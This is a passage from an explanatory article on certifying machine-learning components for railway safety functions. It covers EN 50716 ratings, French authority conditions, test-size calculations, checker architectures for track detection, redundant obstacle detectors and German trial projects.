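| SIL 2 | Not recommended | Not recommended | Highly recommended | Recommended |
| SIL 3 | Not recommended | Not recommended | Mandatory | Recommended |
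| SIL 4 | Not recommended | Not recommended | Mandatory | Recommended |

The traceability column is the railway version of premise 4. EN 50716 recommends a safety bag at every SIL. A safety bag is a separate monitor that prevents the main computer from doing anything unsafe, which is the basic idea of runtime assurance.

### Four unsolved problems

An annex to EN 50716 explains the rating with four problems that neither existing techniques nor those under development can confidently solve.

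1. The training data must be so complete that a situation missing from it is sufficiently unlikely to occur in service.
2. Testers cannot tell how much of the trained software their tests cover, and they cannot use static analysis to fill the gap.
3. Nobody can easily check that the network has learned the right function, because its value lies in handling cases that nobody specified.
4. Small changes to an image can completely change how a network classifies it.

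The second point is too sweeping for small networks, because static analysis can prove bounds on their execution time and certificates can cover whole ranges of states. It is more accurate for networks that process camera images, since nobody can write a formula for all the images that contain a person.

There is also partial progress on the fourth point. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, who all work for the train manufacturer Alstom, describe robustness certificates. For an image x and a network f, such a certificate is a number c for which

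‖δ‖ < c implies f(x + δ) = f(x),

so no change δ smaller than c alters the result. Suppose a detector reports an obstacle whenever its score is above zero, and its Lipschitz constant is 1. If the score for an image is 0.3, no change smaller than 0.3 can make the detector miss the obstacle. If c is too small, the system can brake or hand the decision to a person. The certificate doesn't show that the original answer was right, so it leaves the first and third problems unsolved.

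### The 2026 draft amendment and the ISO/IEC work

National committees received a draft amendment to CENELEC's *Railway Applications* in April 2026, with comments due by June 26. It adds no technical requirements and leaves every rating in Table A.3 unchanged. In line 13, it changes only the cross-reference to the annex. The annex keeps the four problems but drops a sentence that described AI in products as limited to industries without rigorous software verification.

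The draft's main change is to clarify that Table A.3 applies to functions that run in service and does not directly apply to support tools or to the production of source code. The NR rating would therefore not apply if a developer used a language model to draft test cases for a SIL 4 program, although the standard's separate rules for tools still would. If a tool runs in the cloud and its model keeps changing, developers should record the version so that they can reproduce the result.

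The proposal for the amendment, BSI's *NWIP EN 50716:2023/prA1 Railway Applications*, explains that the committee saw no basis for relaxing the ratings because standards for verifying AI in safety-critical systems are still at an early stage. Under the proposal, the amendment would also acknowledge AI's potential in areas that are not safety-critical and give examples. Publication is scheduled for April 2027.

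Broader guidance comes from ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), technical report TR 5469. It covers AI that performs a safety function, conventional safety functions that keep AI-controlled equipment safe, and AI used to develop safety functions. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues note that it recommends architectural safeguards and monitoring during operation, and that it describes code coverage as unsuitable for AI. They conclude that the existing documents don't yet give clear guidelines for safety-critical railway AI. A more detailed specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still under development in September 2026.

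### A learned driver under conventional train protection

The ratings allow a neural policy to drive a train if safety does not depend on it. On lines with automatic train protection, a separate computer continuously compares the train's speed with the highest speed from which it can still stop in time, and applies the brakes if the train is going faster. This is runtime assurance, with a braking curve as the edge of the recoverable set. Railways introduced it long before anyone proposed it for neural networks.

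A policy that chooses throttle and brake settings under this protection, perhaps to save energy, can't make the train pass a stopping point, whatever it computes. If the hazard analysis finds no other danger in the function, its software needs only Basic Integrity, a level at which EN 50716 doesn't advise against machine learning. The policy could then sample its commands at random or send some of them late without weakening the safety case, as long as it can't interfere with the protection computer. The developers would still have to limit emergency stops, because frequent ones can injure passengers and delay other trains.

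Train protection covers only what the signalling system registers, such as speed limits and other trains. It can't detect a tree on the line or a car stuck on a level crossing. A driver in the cab watches for these. If the railway removes the driver, it needs an obstacle detector, and that detector performs a safety function.

### The French authority's conditions

EPSF's *Artificial intelligence* (2023) sets out four conditions under which the French authority could authorise learned components in safety-critical functions. EPSF calls the note an initial collection of thoughts and admits that it has no expertise in machine learning.

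1. Developers must determine and demonstrate an accuracy level for each output within a declared scope of use.
2. A monitoring process must ensure that this accuracy lasts, even as sensors age or new types of signal appear.
3. After an incident, investigators must be able to reproduce what the component did.
4. The people who use or investigate the component must have the skills and tools to judge its outputs critically.

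EPSF counts an output as accurate only if it is correct and arrives in time to be useful. A late detection is therefore an error, and the applicant can include it in the same failure rate as incorrect detections. To make incidents reproducible, developers have to freeze the network before it enters service and record its inputs in a robust "black box". The computer in service must have the same hardware configuration as the one used in the validation tests, which removes one source of rounding differences. If the component drew random numbers, the recorder would also have to store the seed or the numbers themselves.

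None of this excludes a stochastic component in principle, but the detailed conditions apply to supervised learning for perception. EPSF has left components that make safety decisions themselves for later study, so there are no agreed conditions for a reinforcement-learned policy with sole control of the brakes.

The note also explains which errors matter. In its example, a network classifies a camera image as no obstacle, human, animal, tree, rock or smoke. The train continues normally for no obstacle and brakes hard for a human, animal, tree or rock. For smoke, it accelerates to the maximum permitted speed, because stopping beside a fire could set the train alight. Confusing a tree with a rock makes no difference. Classifying a person on the track as no obstacle can be fatal, and classifying them as smoke is worse because the train speeds up. An overall accuracy figure would not distinguish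 between these errors.

Boucault and colleagues think a formal proof of such a network's accuracy is hard to imagine at present, so they expect the evidence to be partly statistical. They do not settle how many tests are enough.

### How many obstacles a test needs

In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Braband of Siemens Mobility and Schäbe of the inspection company TÜV Rheinland propose a way to calculate that number. They treat the network's wrong decisions like random hardware failures and give them a share of the permitted rate of dangerous failures. As with failure-free hours, n correct decisions in a row on representative test cases give 95% confidence that the error probability is at most 3/n.

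Suppose a train meets an obstacle once in 10,000 hours. The detector's function is at SIL 3, which requires fewer than 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, and half of this goes to hardware faults. The network can then miss at most

5 × 10⁻⁸ / 10⁻⁴ = 5 × 10⁻⁴

of the obstacles, or one in 2,000. To show this, it has to detect 6,000 obstacles without a miss. At SIL 4, it would be 60,000.

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues contrast the 80 to 99% accuracy typical of AI models with the hazard rates that SILs require. Comparing the two requires knowing how often obstacles occur, because accuracy is measured per case and hazard rates are measured per hour. If we again assume one obstacle in 10,000 hours, a detector that misses 1% of obstacles causes 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, which is within the range for SIL 1. A detector that misses 20% causes 2 × 10⁻⁵ and doesn't qualify for any SIL.

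Six thousand obstacles would take 60 million hours to appear in normal service. Testers would have to stage most of them on test tracks or simulate them, and the mix of people, vehicles, trees, weather and light would have to match reality. In *The application of artificial intelligence in railway technology for safety-relevant applications*, Braband and Schäbe (2022) consider such tests feasible where data is easy to collect automatically, but they expect practical testing to be enough only for low levels such as SIL 1. Higher levels would usually need an analytical model that explains at least part of how the data arises.

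Braband and Schäbe also ask whether a system with known errors may enter service. If a network gets one validation image wrong, it will get the same image wrong in service and probably similar ones too. They conclude that assessors will probably have to tolerate some known errors, as long as the resulting hazard rate is low enough.

In 2022, Braband and Schäbe found no complete published safety argument for any AI application, and no approval for an AI with sole responsibility for a safety decision. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues wrote in 2026 that railways still use AI only where safety does not depend on it. Braband and Schäbe nevertheless recommend working with the existing standards, because new ones take years to write.

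### A network that proposes and a controller that checks

The French software company CLEARSY has developed a design for calculating how much free track lies ahead. The design does not require proving anything about the neural network. Henon presented it in 2025, and CLEARSY's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026) summarises it.

1. A neural network searches the image from one camera for the track and proposes a path.
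2. A conventional safety controller looks at the image from a second camera. It checks that rails are visible along both sides of the proposed path.
3. The controller checks the geometry. The rails must be parallel and 1,435 mm apart, with curves and slopes that a railway can have.
4. If every check succeeds, the controller calculates the distance to the end of the path. Otherwise it reports a free distance of zero.

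The safety case depends on a single property, that the reported distance never exceeds the true free distance. Developers prove this for the controller alone, which they can build to a high SIL with ordinary methods. Finding the track in an image is hard for a conventional program, but checking a proposed path is much easier, because the program only has to examine the lines the network has found.

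The demonstration is a proof of concept, and the team deliberately used a modest network. They trained it on 650 images from a train simulation game, and it reached about 90% accuracy. According to Henon, its mistakes don't affect safety because the controller rejects any path that fails the checks.

Measuring distance with cameras is one practical difficulty. In an image from a simple camera with a focal length of f pixels, an object of width w at distance d is fw/d pixels wide. If f is 2,000, rails 1.435 m apart appear about 29 pixels apart at 100 m but only 2.6 pixels apart at 1,092 m. At that distance, a half-pixel error changes the estimated distance by roughly 200 m. Henon acknowledges that the demonstration measured distance poorly because its cameras had no zoom.

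### A person between the rails

A harder problem is that two visible rails don't prove that the track is free. Suppose the camera is 3 m above the rails on a straight, level line, and a person 1.7 m tall and 0.5 m wide stands midway between the rails. The line of sight over the person's head reaches the ground 3/(3 − 1.7) = 2.3 times as far from the camera as the person is. At that distance, the 1.435 m gap between the rails looks as wide as 1.435/2.3 = 0.62 m would at the person's position. The gap looks wider at every nearer point, so the person hides neither rail.

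If a person stood between the rails, the controller as Henon describes it would still find two unbroken, parallel rails and accept a path that runs through the person. The network might detect the person and end the path there, but the safety argument is supposed to hold whatever the network does. The argument assumes that only a free track can look like two parallel lines the right distance apart, which is false for narrow obstacles. The assumption works better for a lorry on a level crossing, because the lorry hides both rails.

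The controller can use the network's output to locate the rails, but not to confirm that nobody is between them. For that, it needs its own measurement of the space above the track, for instance from a lidar, which measures distances with laser beams. If the beams are 0.1 degrees apart, they are 17 cm apart at 100 m, and about three of them would hit a person. At 1,000 m they are 1.7 m apart and could all miss. The controller would also have to distinguish a person from tall weeds or a plastic bag, or the train would stop for weeds and bags too, and developers wanted machine learning for this kind of judgement.

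Other errors are less dangerous. When fog, snow or a broken camera hides the rails, the controller reports zero free track and the train brakes. Snow might close the line, but nobody would be hurt by the controller mistaking it for free track.

### Two detectors and a voter

If no conventional program can check the detector, engineers can use two detectors. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) studies driverless freight trains and concludes from the available performance data that a single detector based on machine learning can't meet the hazard rates for SIL 3. It proposes two independent detectors and a voter that "decides to the safe side". The train reacts if either detector reports an obstacle, and if both do, the voter uses the shorter distance.

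This rule suits railways because braking is nearly always safe. For the drone flying towards the mast, neither "left" nor "right" was a safe default, so a voter could not use such a simple rule.

Suppose each detector misses one obstacle in 100. If they fail independently, both miss one in 10,000. With one obstacle every 10,000 hours, the rate of missed obstacles is 10⁻⁸ per hour, which would be within the range for SIL 3. But if the second detector also misses one in ten of the obstacles the first misses, the rate is 10⁻⁷, which is too high. Gleirscher and colleagues suggest that the two detectors could be differently trained neural networks, but these may share errors if they use the same cameras or similar training images. Different sensors, such as a camera and a radar, would make a stronger case for independence.

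The rule causes more false alarms. If a detector examines ten images a second and wrongly reports an obstacle in one image out of a million, it stops the train about every 28 hours. With two such detectors, the train stops about every 14 hours.

### safe.trAIn and later trials

The German research project safe.trAIn, which ran from January 2022 to March 2025, made the most detailed attempt at a railway safety case for a learned detector. It developed obstacle detection for a driverless regional train. According to DIN's *safe.trAIn*, the partners designed the system on paper and validated it in a virtual test field, so the project didn't produce a failure rate for a train in service.

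*Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) describes how the project built its argument. The team listed the ways AI can undermine safety, such as wrong labels, unrepresentative data or a poorly defined operational design domain. For each concern, they tried to set a requirement that evidence could clearly meet or fail. Hardware concerns, for instance, call for tests showing that inference on the train's own computer is fast enough. Some thresholds still depend on expert judgement, because nobody knows exactly how a given flaw in the data affects the risk of an accident.

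The team found suitable methods for 17 of the concerns but could not demonstrate that it had dealt with at least three others.

- **Synthetic data:** no published method sufficiently shows that results from artificial images carry over to real ones.
- **Rare cases:** developers would have to find the unusual situations within the operational design domain and show that the network copes with them. In service, a monitor would have to recognise situations unlike the training data.
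- **Uncertainty:** the safety case needs a reliable way to monitor the network's uncertainty during operation, a topic the project did not address.

These gaps affect the statistical route. If real obstacles are too rare for testing, developers have to rely on artificial ones, and the project couldn't show that these are good enough.

The project did leave useful specifications. VDE, the German electrotechnical association, initiated DIN DKE SPEC 99002, which covers terminology, and DIN DKE SPEC 99004, which describes how to define an operational design domain for a railway AI system and maintain it as conditions change.

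Later trials have moved to real trains in much easier conditions. In AutomatedTrain, Siemens Mobility, Deutsche Bahn and their partners equipped two prototype trains to travel between the depot and the first or last station of their route. According to Digitale Schiene Deutschland, Germany's railway digitalisation programme, these trains carry no passengers and run at no more than 40 km/h. The European train control system (ETCS) supervises them and keeps them away from other trains, so the detector doesn't have to. Railway International's *Siemens Mobility Achieves Milestone in AutomatedTrain Rail Project* reports that a Siemens Mireo can travel from the depot to its departure station without staff on board while continuously checking for obstacles.

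The speed limit makes the detector's task far easier. With the braking and reaction times from the earlier train example, stopping from 40 km/h takes

11.1²/(2 × 0.8) + 11.1 × 2.3 = 103 m,

less than a tenth of the distance from 144 km/h. At 103 m, the hypothetical lidar would still hit a person with two or three beams.

Another German project, RemODtrAIn, keeps a person in charge. It is developing remote control over 5G for trains in depots, according to Railways Africa's *Consortium Develops Secure Remote Control with AI-based Obstacle Detection for Train Operations* (2025). The tests involve an ICE 4 high-speed train in Cologne and a smaller diesel train in Annaberg-Buchholz. AI supports the remote operator by detecting obstacles. EPSF's note points out that an operator can question a false warning but has nothing to question when the AI misses an obstacle. The operator therefore needs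 a camera view good enough to spot the obstacle without the AI's help.
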